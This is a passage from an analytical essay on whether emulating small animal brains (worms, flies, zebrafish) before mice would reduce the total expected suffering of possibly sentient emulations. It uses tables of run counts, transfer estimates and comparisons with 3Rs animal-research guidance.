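Some runs produce almost no organised activity. When Shiu and colleagues shuffled the strengths of the connections, the sugar signal reached the motor neuron for feeding in only one of 100 simulations. In Pugliese's first screen, 184 of the 933 descending neurons produced no activity the team could interpret under any of the random settings. Those neurons account for 2,944 runs.

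Some failed runs might still involve suffering. Modellers call a run a failure when it doesn't produce the output they want, but the rest of the network may still be active. When Pugliese and colleagues added random errors to the wiring, some networks failed to activate any leg motor neurons and others became overactive. A silent network is no cause for concern, but runaway activity in a model of a whole brain might resemble a seizure. A program could measure total activity every few milliseconds and stop any run that had gone silent or out of control. This would save computing time, so researchers would have a reason to do it even if they were sure that flies feel nothing.

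## Whether work on small brains prevents failed runs on mammals

Emulating flies first reduces suffering only if it makes enough mouse runs unnecessary. Whether it does depends on the transfer, t, in the break-even condition. Nobody has measured t, because nobody has emulated a whole mouse brain. But there is some evidence of how well the methods for each step of building an emulation transfer from one animal to another.

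### Mapping the wiring

Mapping has become much cheaper as researchers have moved from worms to flies and fish. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost of the original worm map at $16,500 per neuron and that of recent zebrafish work at roughly $100. In 2018, tracing one fly neuron took a person an average of 11.2 hours. For FlyWire, proofreaders needed about 19 minutes per neuron.

But some early tracing software was developed on mammal tissue. *NeuroADDA* (2025) lists a block of mouse cortex from 2015 among the earliest public datasets for developing such software. The same study tries to adapt tracing software to new tissue, using six datasets from four organisms, including worms and mice. This would hardly be necessary if a program trained on worms worked unchanged on mice. *Towards Generalized Synapse Detection Across Invertebrate Species* (2025) attempts something similar for synapse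 detection, but only among invertebrates.

Small animals also pose problems that mice don't. A two-photon microscope can image 600–800 micrometres deep in a mouse's brain, but often only about 100 in a fly's through the intact cuticle, because the fly's air-filled breathing tubes distort the light. The worm's tough skin keeps out the chemicals used in expansion microscopy, so researchers had to invent a special protocol. Solving these problems does little to help with mice. Researchers developing protein barcodes tested them directly on mouse hippocampus, where the barcodes made automatic tracing eight times as accurate as it was with single-colour methods. Barcodes are harder to use in larval zebrafish because the larvae develop so quickly.

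Better wiring maps prevent some failed runs, because a modeller may waste many runs before discovering that a tracing error is to blame. *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"* (Collins, 2019) describes an early fly model that was less prone to runaway activity than a version with random connections, even though its builders had only estimated the wiring. If mouse brains are similar, waiting for a good map would prevent some runs with seizure-like activity.

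### Telling excitation from inhibition

A modeller also has to know whether each neuron excites or inhibits its targets. Shiu's fly model relied on software that predicted neurons' chemical messengers from electron microscope images of synapses. Researchers could train similar software on mouse synapses of known types, so the method may well work in mice too.

The rule for deciding which neurotransmitters excite neurons and which inhibit them does not carry over from flies to mice. Shiu's fly model treats glutamate as inhibitory, but glutamate is the main excitatory neurotransmitter in the mouse brain. Anyone who applied the fly rule to a mouse would make most of the excitatory connections in the cortex inhibitory. No competent modeller would do this, because physiologists have studied glutamate in mammals for decades. Differences between flies and mice that nobody has noticed yet are a greater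 danger.

### Fitting the unknown numbers

Most of the failed runs that work on small brains could prevent are probably in parameter fitting, because a search can take a huge number of runs. Shiu's model assumes that a connection's strength depends on its number of synapses. Vishwanathan's model of the zebrafish brainstem makes a similar assumption, but divides each count by the total number of synapses the receiving neuron has. Using one fish's wiring, Vishwanathan's model correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons in 20 other fish responded to eye position. Counting synapses therefore works fairly well in parts of both insect and vertebrate brains.

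Predicting neural signals from wiring works less well in the worm. Randi and colleagues activated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act outside synapses.

Another method is to train a model on a task. Lappalainen and colleagues built a network of about 45,000 neurons from the wiring of the fly's visual system and trained it to detect motion in film clips. Neurons of the same type shared settings, so there were far fewer values to find. The trained network reproduced known responses of real fly neurons, but only if the wiring was right and each connection was correctly marked as excitatory or inhibitory. Mouse modellers could also share settings within cell types, but they could not reuse the fly's values.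 The fly's visual system also suits the method unusually well because it repeats the same small circuit hundreds of times.

In 2023, Rimehaug and colleagues found that the Allen Institute's large model of mouse visual cortex did not match some electrical recordings from mice. They improved the model by adjusting the connection strengths and adding feedback from other brain areas. Finishing a fly model first probably would not have revealed the mismatch.

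Programs that learn to predict brain activity without wiring data test transfer more directly. Xu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *CAPT*, trained one on recordings from eight mice and then froze most of it. After they fitted only the parts that describe individual neurons and recording sessions, it predicted activity in larval zebrafish and worms better than rival programs. This transfer went from a larger brain to smaller ones, but the case for starting with small animals needs transfer from smaller brains to larger ones. The result suggests that people who want data from many neurons don't have to begin with small animals. An earlier program that Xu and colleagues mention carried over from monkeys to humans, but its developers retrained all of it.

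Transfer can fail even within a species. In *Forecasting Whole-Brain Neuronal Activity from Volumetric Video* (2025), training a program on two or eight other zebrafish first did not improve its predictions for a new one, but adding 14 percent more data from the new fish did. Zanichelli and colleagues caution against reading much into one negative result. *BrainWideBench* (2026) reports a more encouraging result: programs trained on a large collection of recordings beat programs trained on single sessions. None of these programs is an emulation, so the results show only whether patterns of activity are similar enough across recordings for a program to reuse what it has learned.

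### Bodies and tests

The physics software and the basic loop between a brain model and a virtual body should work for any animal, but the connections between model and body are specific to each species. Eon Systems suggests that more recordings from real flies could replace its hand-chosen settings for turning and walking. A team emulating a mouse would have to make its own recordings, because mice have different neurons. Collins is more hopeful about bodies, because an early virtual worm moved realistically with muscles modelled as simple springs. This suggests that a body may need less detail than a brain.

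Methods for testing a model, such as comparing the real wiring with a shuffled version or predicting withheld recordings, carry over more easily. *ZAPBench* (2025) is a standard test of prediction. A program is given a few seconds or minutes of activity from a zebrafish's brain, predicts the next half minute and is scored on its average error. Once proofreaders finish the same fish's wiring map, researchers can also use the benchmark to test models built on that wiring.

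Nobody can test a whole mouse brain this way, because the largest recordings cover about a million neurons near the surface, or roughly 1 percent of the brain. But even a partial test could reduce the number of runs by showing modellers sooner that a model is not worth pursuing.

### How the nervous systems differ

The worm's nervous system is the easiest to measure but the least like a mouse's. Most worm neurons don't spike, and the motor neurons seem to lack the sodium channels needed to do so. Someone who can model these cells still has to learn how to predict when a mouse neuron will fire. Zebrafish neurons do spike, and the fish's brain has layered structures and more capacity for change than the worm's, so Zanichelli and colleagues consider it a richer test. However, a zebrafish larva's brain can change substantially within days or even hours, which makes it difficult to combine data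 from different fish.

Another advantage for fly researchers is that they can usually find the same neuron in every fly, so they can map it in one fly, record it in a second and silence it in a third. Even genetically identical flies vary, and some consistently prefer to turn left and others right. But learning shapes the wiring of a mouse's cortex much more than that of a fly's brain, and a particular cortical neuron generally has no exact counterpart in another mouse. Mouse modellers therefore need measurements of wiring and activity from the same animal, or must settle for averages over many neurons of one type.

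Differences in cell types also limit how much work on flies carries over to mice. A modeller who found the right settings for every type of fly neuron would still have to find them for every type of mouse neuron. Most whole-brain fly models have fixed synapses, so they have given modellers little practice in simulating the learning that a mouse emulation would need.

### The cases for worms and insects

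Boyden and Körding (2025), in *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, argue for understanding the worm's nervous system first. They compare neuroscience with electronics, where engineers can simulate a microchip because they know how its transistors behave. Transistors come in a few types, but neurons have many parameters, so Boyden and Körding want to measure those parameters throughout one small nervous system. Researchers would activate neurons in a living worm while recording the others, then map the same worm's wiring and molecules. With data from enough worms, they could work out how a neuron's molecules determine its behaviour.

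Rules about molecules seem the most promising way to transfer a lot from worms to mammals, because they could hold even in a mouse neuron that looks nothing like a worm's. But the worm must have the relevant molecules, and often it won't, since the receiving side of its synapses has only about half as many proteins as a mammal's.

Boyden and Körding also cite experiments on the sea slug *Aplysia* and on a cluster of crab neurons, which revealed how enzymes regulate the strength of synapses and how circuits keep their activity stable. Both principles held in mammals. This precedent is encouraging, but it concerns general principles, and an emulation also needs specific parameter values. A modeller who knows that circuits stabilise themselves might include a stabilising rule and avoid many runs with runaway activity, but would still have to find out how strong the rule should be in a mouse.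 Boyden and Körding accept that researchers must test findings from the worm in other animals.

Collins prefers insects, which combine several senses and make fairly complex decisions with small brains. Collins thinks integrate-and-fire neurons are almost certainly too simple for a realistic emulation, but Shiu's model uses them, and 91 percent of its tested predictions were right. Learning which details can be left out could reduce the number of mouse runs, because modellers would have fewer settings to search. But the predictions concerned feeding and grooming, and the details left out of Shiu's model may matter more for behaviour that depends on memory or mood.

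Collins also thinks that a virtual insect could be conscious, and that emulating one would be an early chance to develop ethical guidelines for emulated minds. Such guidelines could help emulated mice even if no technical lesson did. A laboratory used to stopping fly emulations that show abnormal activity might do the same with mice, which would shorten the bad runs but not reduce their number.

### The case for studying mammals directly

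Because microscopes cannot record activity in most of a large brain, the essay in Asterisk proposes learning to predict activity from structure in small brains and applying the method to larger ones. The MICrONS project recorded activity and mapped structure in the same cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, so researchers could instead learn how the two are related in the species they want to emulate. Zanichelli and colleagues count this among the mouse's advantages, along with the many existing measurements of its neurons and synapses.

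But much of the input to a block of cortex comes from parts of the brain that nobody recorded, so a modeller can't tell whether an error comes from the model or from the missing input. In a worm or a larval fish, researchers can hope to record nearly the whole brain. Small brains therefore seem better for testing whether a method works, and mouse tissue seems better for finding the parameter values a mouse model needs.

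This reduces how much credit work on small brains deserves for preventing failed runs on mammals. If mouse researchers would have learned the same lesson from mouse tissue anyway, learning it earlier from a fly emulation saves no runs. Experiments on living mice may also cause suffering, but they don't add to the number of emulation runs.

### Success as a spur to mammalian work

Collins hopes that emulating insects will "galvanize" scientists, businesspeople and policymakers, so that mammalian emulation no longer seems too ambitious to deserve substantial funding. If that funding leads to more failed runs on mammals, the added suffering could cancel the benefits of starting with small animals. Zanichelli and colleagues also expect success in small animals to attract money. They estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, so even a modest increase in money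 or talent could change the field.

Eon is the clearest example so far. It published its account of the virtual fly after a co-founder's post about the fly drew more attention than the team expected. It calls the fly "an important first step", invites academic and industry groups to collaborate, and plans to emulate a mouse next. Eon does not report how much money the demonstration brought in, and it might have pursued a mouse emulation anyway.

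Most of the large mammalian projects did not depend on a successful emulation of a fly brain. The Human Brain Project, MICrONS and the National Institutes of Health's mapping programme all began before the whole-brain fly model of 2024. Some newer projects skip animals. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years, though the model's usefulness and feasibility are in doubt. Much mammalian modelling would therefore probably happen anyway. Success with flies is likely to do more to encourage attempts to emulate a whole mouse from its measured wiring, which are expensive and have few backers.

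Asterisk says that the Human Brain Project's troubles left brain simulation with a stigma. Going straight to a mammal and failing publicly may therefore have discouraged some later work on mammals, and a convincing fly emulation could remove that stigma.

Let r be the factor by which success with flies multiplies the expected number of mouse runs, before any savings, by making a mouse stage more likely or larger. If t is 0.3, as in the earlier example, fly work increases the number of mouse runs when r is more than about 1.43. If t is 0.15, the threshold is about 1.18. Doing the same runs sooner doesn't by itself increase their number, but a company that tries to emulate a mouse before anyone has mapped its brain will have to guess the wiring and will probably need more attempts.

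### A range for the transfer

One way to estimate t is to divide the runs needed to get a mouse emulation working by the problem each run is meant to solve. The shares below are guesses, but they show what someone would have to believe to expect a large transfer.

| Problem | Share of mouse runs | Share of those that small-animal work prevents | Contribution to t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in the map or the software | 20% | 20–60% | 4–12% |
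| Wrong signs or cell types | 10% | 0–20% | 0–2% |
| Unknown settings of neurons and synapses | 50% | 0–20% | 0–10% |
| Connecting brain and body | 20% | 10–40% | 2–8% |
| Total | 100% | | 6–32% |

A transfer of 5 to 30 percent therefore seems defensible for work on worms, flies and fish together, with about 15 percent as a central guess. The transfer from work on worms alone is probably less than 10 percent. The earlier examples used 30 percent, which is the top of the range. A much higher transfer would require a rule that predicts a mouse neuron's settings from its structure or molecules.

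These figures leave out experiments on a finished emulation. Most of the runs in Shiu's study were such experiments, and debugging a fly would not remove the need for similar ones on a mouse. If half of all mouse runs were experiments, the transfer for the whole stage would be half as large.

Researchers could narrow the range before anyone emulates a mouse. When the zebrafish's wiring map is ready, one team could start with the methods and assumptions that worked in flies while another started from scratch. Both could count the runs they needed to reach the same score on *ZAPBench*. The difference would directly measure how much the fly work helps with fish. It would probably be an upper limit on how much the fly work helps with mice, since the fish's brain is much closer in size to the fly's than the mouse's is, and researchers can record most of the fish's brain.

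The MICrONS data allow a test in mice. Researchers could develop a rule for predicting activity from wiring in flies or fish, apply it to the mapped piece of mouse cortex, and compare it with a rule developed on another part of the same cortex. If the rule from flies or fish did nearly as well, the estimate for unknown settings, which matters most in the table, should rise. Laboratories could also publish how many runs they discard and why, which would replace the guessed shares with measured ones. Estimating r would take different evidence, such as asking funders of mouse projects whether a working fly emulation had influenced their decision.

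## Comparing the possible orders with numbers

Assigning a value to every factor lets us compare whole plans. The values below are illustrative. The probabilities, weights and transfers come from ranges that seemed defensible, but the run counts are rough guesses. The totals are not forecasts, but they can show which inputs change the answer.

### Central values

The unit is the mouse-second, the average suffering in one second of a run if the mouse emulation is sentient. For each stage, the table multiplies the number of runs (N), the seconds per run (T), the probability that the animal is sentient (p), the probability that the emulation is sentient if the animal is (q), and the average suffering per second relative to a mouse (s).

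| Stage | N | T | p | q | s | Expected suffering (mouse-seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 300,000 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 6 |
| Fly | 300,000 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.1 | 360 |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.1 | 80 |
| Mouse, with no earlier stage | 100,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.04 | 1 | 4,000 |

The value of q is based on an assumed 40 percent chance that an accurate emulation would share the animal's sentience and an assumed 10 percent chance that a given run is accurate enough. The fly's weight of 0.1 lies between square-root scaling by neuron number and the estimate based on the black soldier fly. The larva has the same weight for lack of a better figure, and the worm's weight is a guess. Shiu's fly study alone probably took well over 100,000 runs, so 300,000 for the whole fly stage is not excessive. The mouse has 100,000 runs, instead of the 1,000 in the earlier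 examples, because it has so many settings to calibrate.

Suppose that worm work makes 3 percent of the mouse runs unnecessary, fly work another 8 percent and fish work another 4 percent. The capped plan allows 50,000 runs at each of these stages. Suppose also that researchers learn most of what there is to learn from those runs, so that the capped plan makes 12 percent of the mouse runs unnecessary instead of 15. The mouse stage has no cap, because a cap there would lower the total under any plan, perhaps by ending the project before it succeeded. All four plans stop at the mouse.

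| Plan | Small-animal stages | Transfer | Mouse stage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ascending order | 446 | 15% | 3,400 | 3,846 |
| Worm, then mouse | 6 | 3% | 3,880 | 3,886 |
| Straight to the mouse | 0 | 0% | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Ascending order with a cap | 101 | 12% | 3,520 | 3,621 |

The capped plan causes the least expected suffering, but only about 9 percent less than going straight to the mouse. The mouse stage produces at least 88 percent of the total in every plan, and no order can reduce the suffering in that stage by a larger share than the transfer.

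The capped plan has the lowest total because of the assumption that researchers learn the most from early runs. If they learned the same amount from every run, the cap would reduce the transfer to about 4 percent, and the full order would have the lowest total.

### The scenarios

Each scenario below changes the central values only as described.

| Scenario | Full order | Worm, then mouse | Straight to the mouse | Capped order | Lowest |
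|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central values | 3,846 | 3,886 | 4,000 | 3,621 | capped |
| High insect sentience (fly p = 0.5) | 4,086 | 3,886 | 4,000 | 3,661 | capped |
| The same, with a fly weight of 2/3 | 7,486 | 3,886 | 4,000 | 4,228 | worm, then mouse |
| A hundred times more fly runs | 39,486 | 3,886 | 4,000 | 3,621 | capped |
| Almost no transfer (every transfer 1/30 as large) | 4,426 | 4,002 | 4,000 | 4,085 | straight to the mouse |
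| Fly success leads to 25% more mouse runs | 4,696 | 3,886 | 4,000 | 4,501 | worm, then mouse |
| Mouse runs a fifth as likely to be accurate enough | 1,126 | 782 | 800 | 805 | worm, then mouse |

With central values, the cap determines the result because it removes most of the fly runs but keeps most of what researchers learn from them. It also determines the result in the second scenario, where a higher probability that flies are sentient makes the full order worse than going straight to the mouse, but 50,000 fly runs still add little expected suffering. In the third scenario, the result depends on the fly's capacity to suffer. If that capacity is weighted at two-thirds of a mouse's, even the capped fly stage causes more expected suffering than it prevents.

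In the fourth scenario, the number of fly runs makes the full order about ten times as bad as the others. The capped plan avoids this only if people obey the cap. Birch proposes licensing companies that try to create artificial sentience candidates, on condition that they sign a code of good practice with rules on transparency. A licence could limit runs, but it would not apply to a hobbyist with a copy of the fly map. Hobbyists will probably run fly models whatever order the laboratories choose, though, and runs that would happen under every plan shouldn't affect the choice because they add the same amount to each total.

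Transfer determines the result of the fifth scenario, although going straight to the mouse beats starting with the worm by only two mouse-seconds. The result of the sixth depends on whether success with flies encourages more work on mice. Accuracy determines the result of the seventh, because avoiding runs of very incomplete mouse models prevents little suffering.

### Where the answer flips

The next table changes one factor at a time and gives the value at which one plan overtakes another. It first compares the full order with no small-animal work, then compares the two plans that do best in most scenarios.

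| Factor | Central value | Straight to the mouse beats the full order | Worm, then mouse beats the capped order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer from the full order, with the other transfers in proportion | 15% | below 11% | below 4% |
| Fly runs, with no change in transfer | 300,000 (50,000 with the cap) | above 430,000 | above 270,000 |
| Probability that flies are sentient | 30% | above 43% | at no value |
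| Fly's weight relative to a mouse | 0.1 | above 0.14 | above 0.54 |
| Mouse runs after success with flies, as a multiple of the runs without it | 1 | above 1.05 | above 1.08 |
| q for the small animals, as a multiple of q for the mouse | 1 | above 1.35 | above 3.8 |

The thresholds for the full order are all close to the central values, and the plausible ranges extend well past most of them. A fly's weight could be anything from 1/500 to 2/3, and the transfer anything from 5 to 30 percent. So we can't determine from this calculation whether the full order is better than going straight to the mouse. The capped order is much less sensitive to beliefs about flies, but an 8 percent increase in mouse runs would still eliminate its advantage. The most useful input to research is probably whether success with flies leads to more work on mice.

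The chance that any software can suffer isn't in the table because it cancels out. The worm's probability of sentience hardly matters either. Even if worms were certainly sentient, the worm stage would add 120 mouse-seconds of suffering at the central weight, the same amount it prevents.

### Changing the runs instead of the order

Going straight to the mouse but shortening each run from 1 second to 0.9 reduces the total to 3,600 mouse-seconds, slightly less than the capped order's total, and larger changes reduce it much further.

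| Change to the mouse runs, with no small-animal stages | Total |
|---|---|
| None | 4,000 |
| Each run 10 percent shorter | 3,600 |
| A fifth fewer runs, through smaller parameter sweeps | 3,200 |
| Each run half as long | 2,000 |
| No pain signals in 80 percent of runs, making those runs a tenth as bad | 1,120 |

With central values, any of the last three would save more than changing the order, and the last two would do so even at the top of the range for transfer. These savings don't depend on how a fly compares with a mouse.

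It is less certain how much of this modellers could achieve in practice. Half-second runs may be long enough to check firing rates but not to test learning, and modellers who get too little information from short runs might do more of them. Nobody can study pain in a model without pain signals, although most debugging has nothing to do with pain. A badly fitted model might still suffer without those signals, and the virtual painkillers Sandberg proposed in the talk reported by Gizmodo might not work in it.

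Rules for living animals already require some of these measures. DPIRD's *Replacement, Reduction and Refinement (3 Rs)*, a guidance page from an Australian government department, quotes the national code on animal research. Activities must last no longer than their aims require, and researchers must not repeat them unless repetition is essential to the project. Applied to emulations, these rules would favour short runs and discourage identical reruns. According to the code, using too few animals can also invalidate an experiment and waste the animals. A sweep too small to find working settings would similarly waste its runs.

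Researchers can combine these changes with any order. Halving the length of every run under the capped plan reduces its total to about 1,811 mouse-seconds. But the changes have to cover the small animals too. If researchers remove pain signals only from the mouse runs, the full order produces a total of 1,398 mouse-seconds, compared with 1,120 for going straight to the mouse. The fly stage still causes as much suffering as before, but there is less mouse suffering for it to prevent.

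### Living animals used along the way

So far the totals cover only software, but every stage also needs animals for recordings and wiring maps.

The central total for going straight to the mouse, 4,000 mouse-seconds, equals about 67 minutes of suffering by one living mouse at the same average intensity. The total is small because the 100,000 runs last only 28 hours altogether and each has a 4 percent chance of involving any suffering. A mouse that suffers at that intensity for an hour in a recording experiment therefore suffers nearly as much as the expected total for the entire emulated mouse stage. The best and worst plans in the central case differ by 379 mouse-seconds, or about six minutes of such suffering.

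The fish stage has a similar problem. The main zebrafish project took hundreds of attempts to get one good dataset. Suppose it used 300 larvae, and each spent an hour in a condition that would be distressing if larvae can suffer. Using the probability and weight from the first table, that comes to 21,600 mouse-seconds, more than five times the emulated total. The larvae may not have been distressed, but even a tenth of this figure would outweigh what the fish stage saves.

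Official statistics show how many animals laboratories use, but not how many are used for brain emulation. The Home Office's *Annual Statistics of Scientific Procedures on Living Animals, Great Britain 2025* (2026) reports about 710,000 procedures for basic research in 2025. Of these, about 24 percent, or 170,000, concerned the nervous system. Across all experimental procedures, 49 percent were mild, 28.9 percent moderate and 1.3 percent severe. The figures leave out flies, worms and fish larvae that cannot yet feed freely, none of which British law protects.

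The European Commission's *Summary report on statistical information on the use of animals* (2026) counts 7.97 million animals used for the first time in the EU and Norway in 2023. They included 3.56 million mice, about 349,000 zebrafish, 328 marmosets and tamarins, and 165 rhesus monkeys. Less than 9 percent of all uses were severe.

Suppose each of the 170,000 nervous-system procedures in Britain each year causes as much suffering as one hour in the life of a mouse emulation that can suffer. Together they equal about 612 million mouse-seconds. Mouse emulations with a q of 4 percent would need almost 500 years of simulated time to match that. At the scale of present projects, living animals therefore matter far more than emulated ones.

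Only the extra animals that an emulation plan requires should count against it. Neuroscientists record from mice and fish for many reasons, and most would continue even if nobody wanted to emulate a brain. Every plan would require some extra mice, because researchers would have to check the finished emulation against living ones.

### Living animals that emulations might replace

Live Science mentions the hope that virtual laboratory animals could replace real ones in scientific and medical research. There is no useful estimate of how many animals they would replace, since no current model can substitute for a whole mouse. Assuming that they would replace even a small share is enough to change the comparison.

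If an accurate mouse emulation has a 40 percent chance of being sentient, running an experiment on it is 40 percent as bad in expectation as running the same experiment on a mouse. Replacing 1 percent of Britain's nervous-system procedures, one for one, would then save about 3.7 million mouse-seconds a year. That is almost 10,000 times the difference between the best and worst orders in the central case. Delaying the replacement by an hour would add more mouse-seconds than choosing the best order over the worst would save.

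This seems to favour whichever plan produces a useful mouse emulation soonest, which may not be the plan that goes straight to the mouse. Schons's timetable for a mouse emulation assumes that researchers first succeed with a smaller brain. If that assumption is right, skipping the small animals could delay replacement by years.

The benefit also depends on how often researchers use the emulation. If it has a 40 percent chance of being sentient, two and a half emulated experiments cause as much expected suffering as one experiment on a living mouse. Software is easy to rerun, and repeating each experiment 30 times, as Shiu's team did with flies, would cause 12 times as much expected suffering as doing it once on a mouse. Researchers could reduce this with virtual painkillers, and they would also need fewer breeding colonies. The Home Office counted 1.22 million procedures for creating and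 breeding genetically altered animals in 2025, 85 percent of them on mice.

A replacement can also increase animal use before it reduces it. *The interplay between replacement, reduction and refinement* (de Boo, Rennie and colleagues, 2005) points out that validating a new method often means comparing it with the old animal test. *One R or the other* (Rodriguez Perez, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) argues that this extra harm may be acceptable if the method later spares enough animals. The same argument could justify a fly stage that fails the break-even test on emulation runs alone. But supporters of the fly stage would have to show that it made replacement more likely or brought it forward, because a large enough promised benefit can make almost any present harm look acceptable.

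### Many harmed slightly or a few harmed severely

Researchers who work with living animals often have to choose between harming many slightly and harming a few severely. For example, they might take one small blood sample from each of twenty mice, or twenty samples from one mouse. Of the three Rs, refinement favours the first option and reduction favours the second.

*Conceptual foundations for a clarified meaning of the 3Rs principles* finds that Russell and Burch's original book clearly puts replacement first but is less explicit about how to rank reduction and refinement. The European directive of 1986, which de Boo and colleagues quote, told researchers to prefer experiments that use the fewest animals, involve the least sensitive ones and cause the least pain. It did not explain what to do if these aims conflicted, as they do in a plan that begins with flies, which uses less sensitive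 animals but more of them.

Some national guidelines put refinement ahead of reduction. De Boo and colleagues explain that this gives each animal's experience priority over the number of animals, so using fewer animals does not justify making each one suffer more. They add that reduction might be preferable if a little extra discomfort would spare many animals. The Australian code that DPIRD quotes says that reducing numbers should not result in greater harm to the animals used. In Britain, the Home Office's *Use, Keeping Alive and Re-use Advice Note* is less definite and aims for a "rational balance" between refinement and reduction.

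Surveys suggest that researchers usually prefer to spread harm across more animals. Rodriguez Perez and colleagues describe a 2014 survey in Portugal by Nuno Franco and Anna Olsson, in which 87 percent of respondents preferred the housing option that was better for each mouse, even if it took twice as many mice. Franco, Sandøe and Olsson later surveyed researchers in four countries and found similar results on this question (*Researchers’ attitudes to the 3Rs*, 2018).

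The 2014 respondents were more divided over whether to run 20 trials on one mouse or one trial on each of 20 mice. About a third of those who chose to use 20 mice said they would use fewer animals if the animals were dogs, rhesus monkeys or chimpanzees. They may have thought that using a monkey at all was a serious harm, even in a mild experiment. The question did not cover flies or fish, so the answers are only indirect evidence about what researchers would think of using more flies to spare mice.

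The closest parallel is the choice between using fewer mice and using a larger number of fish, which Lauwereyns, Bajramovic and colleagues (2024) consider in *Toward a common interpretation of the 3Rs principles in animal research*. Most members of a European network of specialists approved their proposal, which concludes that this choice requires a case-by-case assessment of the science, the harms and the benefits. They class a switch to another species as refinement, not replacement, and warn that knowledge of how sentience differs between species is still limited.

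In the central case, the full ascending order replaces 100,000 mouse runs with 85,000 mouse runs and 700,000 runs on smaller animals. The remaining mouse runs are no milder unless fly work also teaches modellers how to prevent the worst states in a mouse. Without that knowledge, the plan does little to satisfy guidelines that put refinement first, even though each fly run is probably less bad than a mouse run. Shorter runs and virtual painkillers would do more, because they would reduce the harm to each individual.

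Emulations also change the dilemma. A living mouse that undergoes twenty procedures remembers them and may carry injuries from one to the next, so the harm adds up. An emulated mouse carries over no memories or injuries if each run starts from the same saved state. It suffers severely over time only if the operators save its state after each procedure and continue from there. By returning to the original state, they can keep the burden in each run low without using another animal, although the total is no smaller if every copy counts.
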